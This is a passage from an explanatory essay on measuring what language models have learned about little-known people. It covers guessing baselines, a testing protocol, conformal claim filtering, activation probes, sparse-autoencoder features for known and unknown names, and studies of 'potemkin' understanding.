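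*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 open models with a much longer list of possible answers. For each fact about a person, Staufer calculated how strongly the model linked the name to the true answer and to 100 others of the same type, such as 100 other birthplaces. The model passed if the true answer ranked first. The test covered the occupation, languages, birthplace, gender and citizenship of 200 people from Wikidata, half of them prominent online and half not. Staufer worded each fact in 11 ways.

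Llama 3.1 8B passed 38.8% of the time for the prominent people and 22.4% for the others. Staufer describes these figures both as the share of wordings in which the true answer came first and as requiring it to come first in all 11 wordings, so their exact meaning is unclear. Either way, they are well above the roughly 1% expected from random choice. The 70-billion-weight version scored 18.7% for the less prominent people, slightly worse than the 8B model.

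Many of the wrong answers were implausible because they were picked at random from Wikidata. A list of 100 birthplaces from around the world contains few in Norway, so a model that guessed only that Eikhaugen was Norwegian could rule out nearly the whole list. The alternatives must be plausible for a Norwegian marine biologist of her age, and the true answer must not stand out, as Gothenburg does when it is the only Swedish city on the list.

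### What a guess would score

The cleanest way to allow for guessing is to ask the same question about other names. Staufer's score does this with variants of the person's name. For a possible answer v, it comes to:

score(v) = ln P(v, given the real name) − average of ln P(v, given a similar name)

Staufer's full formula also includes terms for the nameless "This person", but they cancel out at the setting used in the study. Suppose a model gives Bergen a 50% probability as Eikhaugen's university and Gothenburg 30%. For similar names, it gives Bergen 60% and Gothenburg 10%. Bergen scores ln(0.5/0.6), or about −0.2, and Gothenburg scores ln(0.3/0.1), or about 1.1. Bergen is the model's most likely answer, but Eikhaugen's name triples the probability of Gothenburg compared with similar names, which suggests that the model has learned something about her.

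The baseline depends on which similar names are chosen. Staufer's examples for Jane Doe are "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod". Scrambling a name can remove the clues to nationality and gender that a guesser relies on, and the baseline will then be too low. Other Norwegian women's names would be a better comparison for Eikhaugen.

The results for ordinary people in Staufer and Morehouse's audit show why a baseline is necessary. GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time on 11 of 50 features of European Union residents, including gender, hair colour and languages, but a name often indicates someone's gender and probable first language. Staufer and Morehouse stress that the model also predicted blue eyes correctly, although brown eyes are the most common worldwide. A model guessing from a Scandinavian name should also predict blue eyes, so the baseline should be people with similar names rather than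 the whole world.

A tester without access to probabilities can adapt the idea to a whole biography. The tester chooses eight facts about Eikhaugen, then asks the model for the same eight details about her and about 20 invented Norwegian marine biologists of her generation. The tester marks every answer against Eikhaugen's facts, including the answers about the invented biologists. If the model has learned nothing about her, her name is one of 21 and has at most a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of getting the highest score alone. With 99 invented names, that chance falls to 1%. The calculation assumes that the invented names sound as Norwegian and are as unusual as hers.

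### Rewording and reversing the question

A model that knows a fact should also get it right when the wording changes. In Staufer's test, Llama 3.1 8B passed on more than 80% of the facts about prominent people when it had to succeed in only one of the 11 wordings, roughly twice its rate under the stricter count. The lenient count makes it easier to pass by guessing, because a random choice among about 100 answers has a 10% chance of being right at least once in 11 independent tries.

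Adding true facts about the person to the question lowered every model's pass rate. Staufer suggests this is because the added facts make more continuations plausible for the model. This is a reason to keep the questions short, which also reveals less about the person.

Changing the clues a guesser would use reveals more than rewording the question, because an obvious guess will survive rewording as easily as knowledge does. If a tester asks about "the Swedish marine biologist Marit Eikhaugen", a model that is guessing will probably move her university to Sweden. A model that knows her should name the same university as before or object that she is Norwegian. An unchanged answer is clearer evidence of knowledge than a changed one is of guessing, because a model may go along with a false premise despite knowing better.

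A tester might also reverse the question, leaving out her name, and ask which marine biologist took a doctorate in Gothenburg in 1979 with a thesis on cold-water corals. The name Eikhaugen is hard to guess, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the model has learned about her. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because models often can't recall in one direction what they learned in the other.

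### Stated confidence and claim removal

The simplest test is to ask the chatbot how sure it is. Farquhar and colleagues tried a more careful version, in which a model sees several of its own answers and then judges whether its main answer is true. The model gave "true" a higher probability for a right answer than for a wrong one about 70% of the time. Semantic entropy distinguished the two 79% of the time. The self-judging method seemed to work better with larger models. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a similar question distinguished consistent errors from right answers 53–75% of the time, so it can catch some errors that repeated sampling misses.

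When a language model says it is 90% confident in its claims, the share that are true is often not nine in ten. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate claims from 0 to 1, and the ratings clustered on a few values. They describe such scores as far from calibrated.

Conformal methods can turn even poor confidence scores into a guarantee by comparing them with a set of claims that somebody has checked. Suppose a tester has 99 biographies with a confidence score and a verdict for every claim. For each biography, the tester finds the lowest cutoff score that removes every false claim, then uses the 90th lowest of these 99 cutoffs to filter new biographies. If the next person comes from the same population, the filtered biography has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims, though a biography with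 every claim removed also counts as having none.

Emmenegger and colleagues trace this approach to work by Mohri and Hashimoto in 2024, which others extended in 2024 and 2025. They object that cutting claims can leave a text incoherent, and that a language model may add new false claims when it repairs the gaps. Their method looks for a complete biography with a high enough score, and abstains if it can't find one. The score is the product of the individual claims' ratings, so five claims each rated 0.9 give about 0.59. In their tests on biographies and mathematics, the method produced more useful answers than filtering did, with the same guarantee.

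The guarantee covers the average over a population, not each person in it. If 80% of the people are famous and 2% of their biographies contain an error, the overall rate would still be 10% even if 42% of the other biographies contained one. A filter calibrated on people with Wikipedia articles provides no guarantee for people without one.

Removing doubtful claims doesn't separate knowledge from guessing either. The claims most likely to remain in Eikhaugen's biography are that she is Norwegian and a marine biologist, which the model could copy from the question. Her supervisor's name is a much better test of what the model knows, but it might be removed first.

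### A protocol for one little-known person

A tester can combine these tests to find out what a chatbot has learned about one person. The order below starts with open questions so that the tester reveals as little as possible. This order is a proposal, and nobody has measured its error rate.

1. **Fix the facts and the identity.** Get about eight facts from the person or from documents before asking the chatbot anything. Choose details that are hard to guess, such as a supervisor or a thesis title, and look for other people with the same name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* shows why this matters, since a biography can combine true facts about several people.
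2. **Prepare the comparisons.** Invent 20 names that suit the person's nationality, gender and generation, and check that a web search finds none of them. Add one well-documented person in the same profession. Turn search and memory off, and start a new chat for every question.
3. **Ask whether the chatbot has information about each person.** Then ask for the eight details, ten times each, with the same wording for every name. For the person and the 20 invented names, this makes 1,680 answers, which a short program can collect.
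4. **Compare the scores.** Mark all the answers against the real person's facts, and see whether the real name scores higher than every invented one. Look at how much the answers vary as well as how many are right.
5. **Reword the questions and change the clues.** Ask each question in three other ways, let the chatbot reason before it answers, and try a wrong nationality or profession.
6. **Offer near misses** for the details it got wrong. Use the same options for the invented names, to find out which one a guesser prefers.
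7. **Reverse the questions** whose answers point to only one person, leaving out the name.
8. **Ask for its confidence last,** and give this the least weight.

The results would justify different conclusions:

| Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| The chatbot declines for the real and invented names but answers about the well-documented person | It offers no information about the person, though its weights may still hold some |
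| It declines for everybody | No conclusion, because it may decline all questions about people |
| It answers for all the names, and the real one scores no higher | No evidence of knowledge, even if some details are right |
| The real name scores highest, with steady right answers that survive rewording | It has learned those details, but not necessarily any others |
| The real name scores highest, but the answers vary | It has probably learned something but recalls it unreliably |
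| It gives a steady wrong answer, and the same one for the invented names | It is making an obvious guess |
| It gives a steady wrong answer for the real name only | It may have learned an error or a fact about a namesake, or settled on an arbitrary guess |
| It picks the true detail among near misses much more often for the real name | It has a trace of the fact but can't reliably state it |
| It names the person in answer to a reversed question | Strong evidence that it has learned about them |

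Suppose that nine times out of ten the chatbot writes that Eikhaugen took her doctorate in Bergen, and that it writes the same about most of the invented biologists. Given four universities to choose from, it picks Gothenburg for her in 14 of 20 tries, but for the invented names in only about two of 20. The tester could conclude that the original sentence about Bergen was a guess, but that the model had learned something that connects Eikhaugen with Gothenburg.

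## Signals inside the model that it knows a person

Someone who can only question a chatbot has to infer from its answers that it has learned something connecting Eikhaugen with Gothenburg. A researcher with the model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while it reads her name. If those numbers differ between people the model has learned about and people it hasn't, the researcher could use them to detect a guess before the model starts its answer.

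### Probes and learned features

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises in each of its layers. The list for the last token of "Marit Eikhaugen" may hold information the model has retrieved about her. Nobody chose what the numbers mean, so researchers need a method for reading them.

One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a single property from the activations. To find out whether activations reveal that an answer is right, researchers mark thousands of answers as right or wrong and fit the probe to those marks. A simple probe computes:

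score = σ(θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ)

Here the z's are activations, the θ's are the fitted weights, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on people it was not trained on, the activations contain information that correlates with correct answers. That information could be how famous the person is, and the model might not use it.

Another method starts without any marks. A program called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each list of activations, x, from a few directions out of a very large stock:

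x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The directions d and the constant b stay the same for every text, but the strengths a change, and most are zero at any moment. These directions are learned features, and many respond to one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so the label is a human interpretation. They can also strengthen or remove a feature while the model runs, which they call steering. If this changes the answer, the feature can influence what the model writes, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show.

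Both methods require access to the model's internals. Outsiders can therefore use them on open models but not on most commercial chatbots.

### Estimating knowledge from a name alone

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave models only the words "This document describes" and a name. They read the activations at the end of the name, about three quarters of the way through the model's layers, and trained a probe on them to predict what share of questions about the subject the model would answer correctly. They used 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with about five questions each, and kept a fifth of the subjects for testing.

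In six models, all now old, the predictions correlated with the model's actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. The predictions were also lower for subjects on which the models declined to answer more questions. A probe trained on biographies predicted their FActScores with a correlation of 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B. The probe's advantage over popularity is less secure for biographies, because a logarithmic measure of page views reached 0.65 for Vicuna.

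Fine-tuning is a stronger test because it changes what a model has learned about a subject without changing the subject's fame. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 subjects, one subject at a time. On average, the model's accuracy on the subject rose by 16 percentage points and the probe's estimate rose by 18.

Fine-tuning also made the model worse at questions about other subjects, while the estimates for them hardly changed. The researchers picked 85 of these subjects, on which accuracy had fallen from 50% to 24%. They copied the activations for each name from a middle layer to the second-to-last one, bypassing the layers between, and accuracy returned to within a percentage point of its original level. The model still held the information, but its later layers had kept that information from reaching the answer.

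The probe gives one number per person, which doesn't show which facts the model knows. An estimate of 55% for Eikhaugen, for example, wouldn't show whether the model knew her university. The probe's estimates also tend to be too high for the subjects a model knows least about, which is a serious weakness when the subject is a minor scientist.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models on facts about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active on most names in one group and few in the other.

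Some features separated known from unknown names for all four kinds of name. One responds to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some names may have counted as "known" only because the model guessed correctly. They also left out names for which the model got exactly one fact right, so the clean separation is little evidence about people the model knows only slightly.

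Steering had a large effect on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it even declined to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, the model declined far less often than usual. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. The unaltered model declined to say when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born. With the known-name feature strengthened, it called him a professional baseball player and gave his birth date as 1 August 1994.

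The added signal was about twice as large as the activations, so these experiments are better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they do in ordinary use. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features affect the retrieval of facts as well as the decision to decline. Certain parts of the model, called attention heads, carry facts from the name to the place where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads draw less on the name, even when the name was familiar. The researchers found the features in the base model, before any chat training, so the model probably learns to recognise names in pretraining and later learns to decline when it doesn't recognise one.

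### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in the company's chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they replaced parts of the model with 30 million learned features and traced how these strengthened or suppressed one another. They then altered features in the original model to check the result.

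When researchers asked a chatbot which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it had no record of him. Outside the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Tracing the model's internal features suggests that the chatbot declines by default. Any question activates a group of "can't answer" features, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. Michael Jordan's name instead activates features for known names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the chatbot answers "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

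The mechanism can also fail without any interference. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the chatbot named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that other people wrote. Some of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they helped to suppress the "can't answer" group. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the chatbot declined to answer. It declined without this intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study.

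The features that permit an answer thus respond largely to the name, but a correct answer requires a particular fact. This matters most for people the model knows little about. If a model has never come across Eikhaugen, it may decline to answer, as it does by default. If it has learned from one page that she studied corals, but not at which university, her name may be familiar enough to suppress that default, and the model then supplies Bergen.

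A little knowledge could therefore make wrong answers more common. Suppose a model declines to answer 80% of questions about strangers but only 20% of those about people it knows slightly, and half of its answers about the second group are right. It will be wrong on 40% of questions about people it knows slightly and on at most 20% of questions about strangers.

These cases don't show how often this happens, because Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Some interventions also failed. Switching on the unfamiliar-name features did not make the chatbot decline the question about Jordan, so the traced mechanism only partly determines whether it answers.

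### Familiarity, difficulty or truth

The main objection to probes is that they may detect popularity or easy questions instead of truth. Models are right more often about famous people, so a probe that detected only fame would still do well on a set of questions about both famous and obscure people.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this by separating two kinds of error. A model that wrongly says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a real association with his name, while one that says an obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland may not be drawing on any information about her. To sort 12,293 answers, they blocked the flow of information from the name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They counted an error as driven by the name if the probabilities changed more than they did for the average right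 answer.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The third column shows how often detection methods ranked a right answer as more reliable than a wrong one (chance is 50%). The last column shows how often a model declined to answer after the researchers trained it to refuse that kind of question.

| Kind of error | Number | Ranked correctly | Declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven by the name | 1,406 | 48–69% | 33% |
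| Not driven by the name | 7,381 | 86–93% | 82% |

The signals mostly show whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject, and are a much weaker guide to whether the answer is true. Some of the overlap between name-driven errors and right answers comes from how the researchers sorted them. But both kinds of answer also responded similarly when the researchers disturbed the activations for the name itself, which they had not used for the sorting.

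This is less of a problem for somebody who wants to know whether a model has learned anything about Eikhaugen, since they are looking for familiarity. The easily detected errors are also the most common ones for obscure subjects. In the least popular group, 94% of answers were errors not driven by the name and 1% were name-driven errors, compared with 34% and 14% in the most popular group.

The wording of a question can also indicate how likely a model is to fail. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) point out in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that if a model is good at science and poor at history, a probe can predict its errors just by recognising the topic. They estimate how well errors can be predicted from the question alone and subtract this from the probe's score. Their analysis suggests that existing methods rely heavily on the question.

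*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control. It compares each probe with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its year, topic, length and keywords, and counts only the probe's improvement over that classifier. It also includes obscure questions about events before the model's training ended. Without them, a probe could do well just by detecting recent dates.

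An older control is to train the same probe on random labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) traces it to Hewitt and Liang in 2019. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels, its score reflects its capacity to memorise and not the activations. This control can't rule out that the probe is reading popularity, because popularity is a real property of the subject and a probe that reads it will also fail on random labels.

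Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to build a control into the labels. They added "True" or "False" to a model's answers and trained a probe to tell whether the added word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer nor the added word alone predicted the label. They trained the probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on PopQA. In three small models, these probes ranked correct labels above incorrect ones 57–68% of the time, compared with 54–64% for ordinary probes.

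The control is weaker than Bhandari and colleagues suggest. A probe could still beat chance without any information about the answer by combining the added word with the subject's fame, predicting that "True" is correct for famous people and "False" for obscure ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes another possible confound, which is that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than what a model believes.

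### Facts a model ranks correctly but does not say

Comparing several answers to the same question gets round much of this objection, because the person's fame and the question's difficulty are then the same for every answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this with about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, which are hard to guess. Three open models with seven to nine billion weights each gave 1,000 answers to every question. The researchers added the true answer if it had not come up, and measured knowledge as:

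K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The researchers show two right answers and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer ranked higher in three pairs by the model's probability of writing each answer, in five by its judgement of whether each answer was true, and in all eight by a probe on its activations.

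The probe did best for every model and type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best method using only the model's output probabilities, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those the model never got right, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one. Luck could explain this only if those questions had about five different wrong answers each, and 1,000 tries at a hard question probably produce many more. A more plausible concern than luck is that the probe may have preferred the added answer, a real name from a database, to names the model had invented.

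If the result holds, repeated sampling, which tests a model from the outside instead of probing its internals, would miss these facts completely. The models resemble the one that could recite biographies of invented people but not answer questions about them, because in both cases the usual question doesn't elicit facts stored in the weights.

### Detecting errors without repairing them

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether a model's errors could be corrected by pushing its activations along a direction that a probe had found to separate right answers from wrong ones. They used 500 trivia questions and seven models of up to seven billion weights, and pushed at six strengths, including in the opposite direction. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

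A likely reason is that such a direction distinguishes right from wrong in general but does not contain the missing fact. If a model has learned nothing about Eikhaugen, pushing it towards "right" cannot supply Gothenburg. Roy and colleagues also changed only one layer, just before the first word of the answer, so other interventions might work better.

A wrong answer can sometimes be corrected when the model has stored the fact. Gottesman and Geva recovered lost answers by bypassing some layers. In *Inside-Out*, using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the true answer to the list where it was missing would have raised accuracy further, to 32.0%, so the models' failure to produce right answers lowered accuracy by more than the probe raised it.

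In the test by Roy and colleagues, the probability a model gave to its own answer was a better guide than a probe to whether the answer was right, at least in the five models with 410 million weights or more. For Qwen2.5-7B, this probability ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 67% for the probe. (The largest gap is 15.7 points in the paper's abstract but 10.1 in its table of results.) But a probe can raise a warning before the model starts to answer, in time for the system to search the web instead.

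Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, also use a model's probabilities instead of its activations. They compare how likely the model is to write a claim after a prompt for a true statement and after a prompt for a false one:

evidence = log P(claim, given "true") − log P(claim, given "false")

The subtraction removes much of the likelihood a claim gets for other reasons, such as using common words. Averaged over models, this score ranked true statements above false ones 78% of the time in English but only 58% in Hindi.

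Srey and colleagues then trained Qwen-3.5-4B to give Hindi statements the same evidence score as their English translations. For comparison, they trained another copy to match both probabilities separately. Each version wrote Hindi biographies of 50 people from the FActScore set, and a language model judged the claims.

| Model | Claims per biography | Right claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
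| Before training | 11.7 | 3.2 | 27.5% |
| Trained to match the evidence score | 10.9 | 3.6 | 32.9% |
| Trained to match both probabilities | 8.3 | 2.7 | 32.4% |

Both kinds of training raised precision by about five points, but the second did so by making the model write less. Matching the evidence score removed about 1.2 wrong claims per biography and added 0.4 correct ones, though with only 50 people that gain could be due to chance. In English, the same model's precision rose by one point while its correct claims fell from 5.3 to 4.9.

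Before any of this training, the model made 5.3 correct claims per biography in English and 3.2 in Hindi, although the biographies contained similar numbers of claims. The model had therefore learned more than its Hindi biographies showed, so a tester who gets a poor biography of Eikhaugen in one language should try another before concluding that the model knows little about her.

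## Being able to describe a subject and being able to use the description

A model may know Marit Eikhaugen's birth year and still accept a claim that she supervised doctoral students as a teenager. It would then understand little about her, by the working definition. Tests of factual knowledge can't detect this failure because they only check whether the model can state the facts. Researchers have mostly studied the gap between describing a subject and using the description by testing models on concepts, such as the haiku, and they disagree about what the gap proves.

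### Correct definitions and wrong examples

A few exam questions are usually enough to show whether a student understands haikus. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will both define and write haikus incorrectly, so a single question can expose the mistake.

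They put the argument formally. Let X be all the texts that bear on a concept, including definitions and examples. An interpretation f gives each text a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it is not. The correct interpretation is f\*, and Fₕ is the set of all interpretations that a person might hold. A keystone S is a smallest possible set of texts for which:

if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

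A person who gets the keystone right must therefore understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the keystone right but f differs from f\* somewhere else. The term comes from the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. An exam written for people is a valid test of models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do, which nobody has shown.

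Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They also had to classify examples (do these two words form a slant rhyme?), generate examples under constraints, and edit examples, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but when it had to write a line that rhymed with "out", it ended the line with "soft". When asked separately, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

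The table shows how often the models failed after defining a concept correctly.

| Task | Published rate | Wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% | 24–33% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 23–62% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 29–52% |

The published classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so random guessing would score 1. The other two rates are not scaled this way.

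A model might misapply a concept because its idea of the concept is consistently wrong, or because its ideas conflict. Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and later judge whether what they had written was an example. GPT-4o's judgement conflicted with its earlier answer 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini. GPT-4o's failures therefore can't all come from one consistent misunderstanding.

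The claim that no human would answer like this is the weakest part of the argument, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, but guesses that people would still fail less often than the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed these did only modestly better on ten further questions. This partly answers the complaint that a definition is too easy a test, but it doesn't show how people would do. Some of the answers marked wrong may also be matters of opinion, such as whether the writer of a Reddit post shows a particular bias.

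The test doesn't transfer directly to biographies. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a set of rules that describe objects, and they cite Abraham Lincoln's birth in 1809 as a fact that isn't a concept. Eikhaugen's birth year has no further instances to classify or generate, so a model that gets it wrong may lack only that fact. The warning about exams still applies, because a person who writes a good paragraph about Eikhaugen can nearly always answer simple questions about what it implies, and a tester can't assume the same of a model.

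### The same design with newer models

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) adapted the design to puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues also asked the model to write the rule as a program, judge whether five other pairs obey it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work back from a result to a possible starting grid.

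Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63–89% of the puzzles in the usual form, but passed all five extra tasks on only 21–58% of them. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks, since a model that passes each of five independent tasks 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time.

Beger and colleagues also conclude that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. They looked at cases in which a model's program worked on the puzzle's own examples but the model's answer to another task was wrong. The program gave the same wrong answer in only 21% of these cases. A wrong answer always contradicts a fully correct program, so this figure is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it seems. It mainly limits another explanation, that the model faithfully applied a program with a hidden flaw, to about a fifth of the errors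 at most.

The models also had to work out the rule again for each task, so a model may have found it once and missed it the next time. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles that it had passed and compared five different tasks with five repeats of one task. The different tasks exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials and the repeats in 20.2%. Without the task of creating a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Much of what looks like an inability to use a known rule may therefore be unreliability that also shows up when the same task is repeated.

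### Producing text and answering questions about it

An earlier study compared writing with reading. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking text without the understanding that a person would need to produce it. If g is a score for producing answers to a task t and u is a score for understanding them, their hypothesis is:

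g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

In words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand the material better by a clear margin, ε.

One study compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. On ten, at least one model wrote better answers than people did but was worse at choosing the right answer from a list. Both models showed this pattern on seven. In a task with news summaries, GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

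West and colleagues also questioned models about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. People answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. West and colleagues assumed that people would be even more accurate about their own texts, but did not test this.

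Both models are now out of date, and more recent studies test related gaps instead of repeating the experiment. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models recognise facts better than they produce them. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, and the models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. Asked about basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. This doesn't refute West and colleagues, who compared models with people, because a model can recognise more than it can produce and still recognise less than a person who writes equally well.

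Davidson and colleagues also replaced some of the invented facts with new versions and trained the models on those. The models then gave the new answer to an open question, but answered yes to both the old and the new version when asked about each. Such a model might answer that Eikhaugen took her doctorate in Gothenburg and also answer yes when asked whether she took it in Bergen, without detecting the contradiction.

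### Abilities that are present but poorly joined

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, disagree with the suggestion in the word "potemkin" that there is nothing behind the correct definition. They compare a language model to a jury whose members, some expert and some careless, add notes to a shared pile and must return one verdict. Such a polyphonic (many-voiced) system can contain a sound procedure and still give a wrong answer.

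GPT-4o could explain the ABAB scheme and could tell that "out" doesn't rhyme with "soft", but it still wrote a line that didn't rhyme. We can't tell why from the line alone. The model may have lacked a mechanism for writing a rhyme, or the mechanism may have been present but inactive, misapplied, or weaker than a competing one. The model may also have been unable to do enough computation before it had to answer.

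Queloz and Beckmann give an example in which researchers looked inside a model to find the source of its errors. Vafa and colleagues had trained a small model on the turns of taxi journeys in Manhattan. It sometimes produced routes that no street layout would allow, and they concluded that it was far from having learned the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later recovered an accurate map from the model's activations. They traced the errors to the mechanism that located the taxi on the map, which became unreliable on long journeys and detours.

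In simpler tasks, too, models can use the same rule better in one way than in another. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models were much better at judging single words than at listing all the words that fit, yet they could turn the rule into a working program almost perfectly. When GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, the gap between its scores for judging and listing fell from 0.26 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. It evidently could list the words but needed more steps to do so.

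More reasoning doesn't always enable a model to use what it can describe. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a test in which models had to spot falsified definitions. In 78 cases, both of the reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one of the other models rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model mentioned the flaw while working through a definition, then accepted the definition anyway.

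Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if it contains mechanisms that mirror the relevant structure of the subject, and if the case activates those mechanisms correctly and they control the answer. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general the mechanisms are, from its hold, meaning how reliably they determine what the model writes. A model with deep understanding but a weak hold can make the same mistakes as one with shallow understanding.

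By this definition, GPT-4o did not understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft", so the two accounts agree about that line. They differ on whether the failure makes the correct explanation an illusion. Queloz and Beckmann are right that it doesn't, but their reply could be used to excuse almost any mistake. Claiming that a model has an ability it failed to show requires separate evidence, such as an accurate map in the activations or a right answer after more reasoning. Mancoridis and colleagues' point about exams also holds, because a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use.

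### Whether understanding requires truth

A person can also understand a subject and describe it wrongly. Suppose an assistant who worked with Eikhaugen for twenty years writes a tribute to her. The assistant can explain why her surveys mattered and what she would have thought of a new kind of trawl, but wrongly gives her birth year as 1946. Hardly anyone would conclude from this mistake that the assistant doesn't understand her career.

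Philosophers disagree about how much someone can get wrong about a subject and still understand it. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), argues that the central claims must be true, though peripheral ones can be false. On his view, understanding a subject means grasping how the claims about it fit together, and someone whose central claims are false has grasped how a fiction fits together.

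Kvanvig is more lenient about luck. He imagines someone who can correctly answer any question about how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America, but whose beliefs are true only by accident. He argues that this person understands the history without knowing it. If he is right, a model whose lucky guesses about Eikhaugen formed a true and well-connected account might understand her career without knowing the facts about it. The working definition would rule this out, because it requires the model to know the facts it uses.

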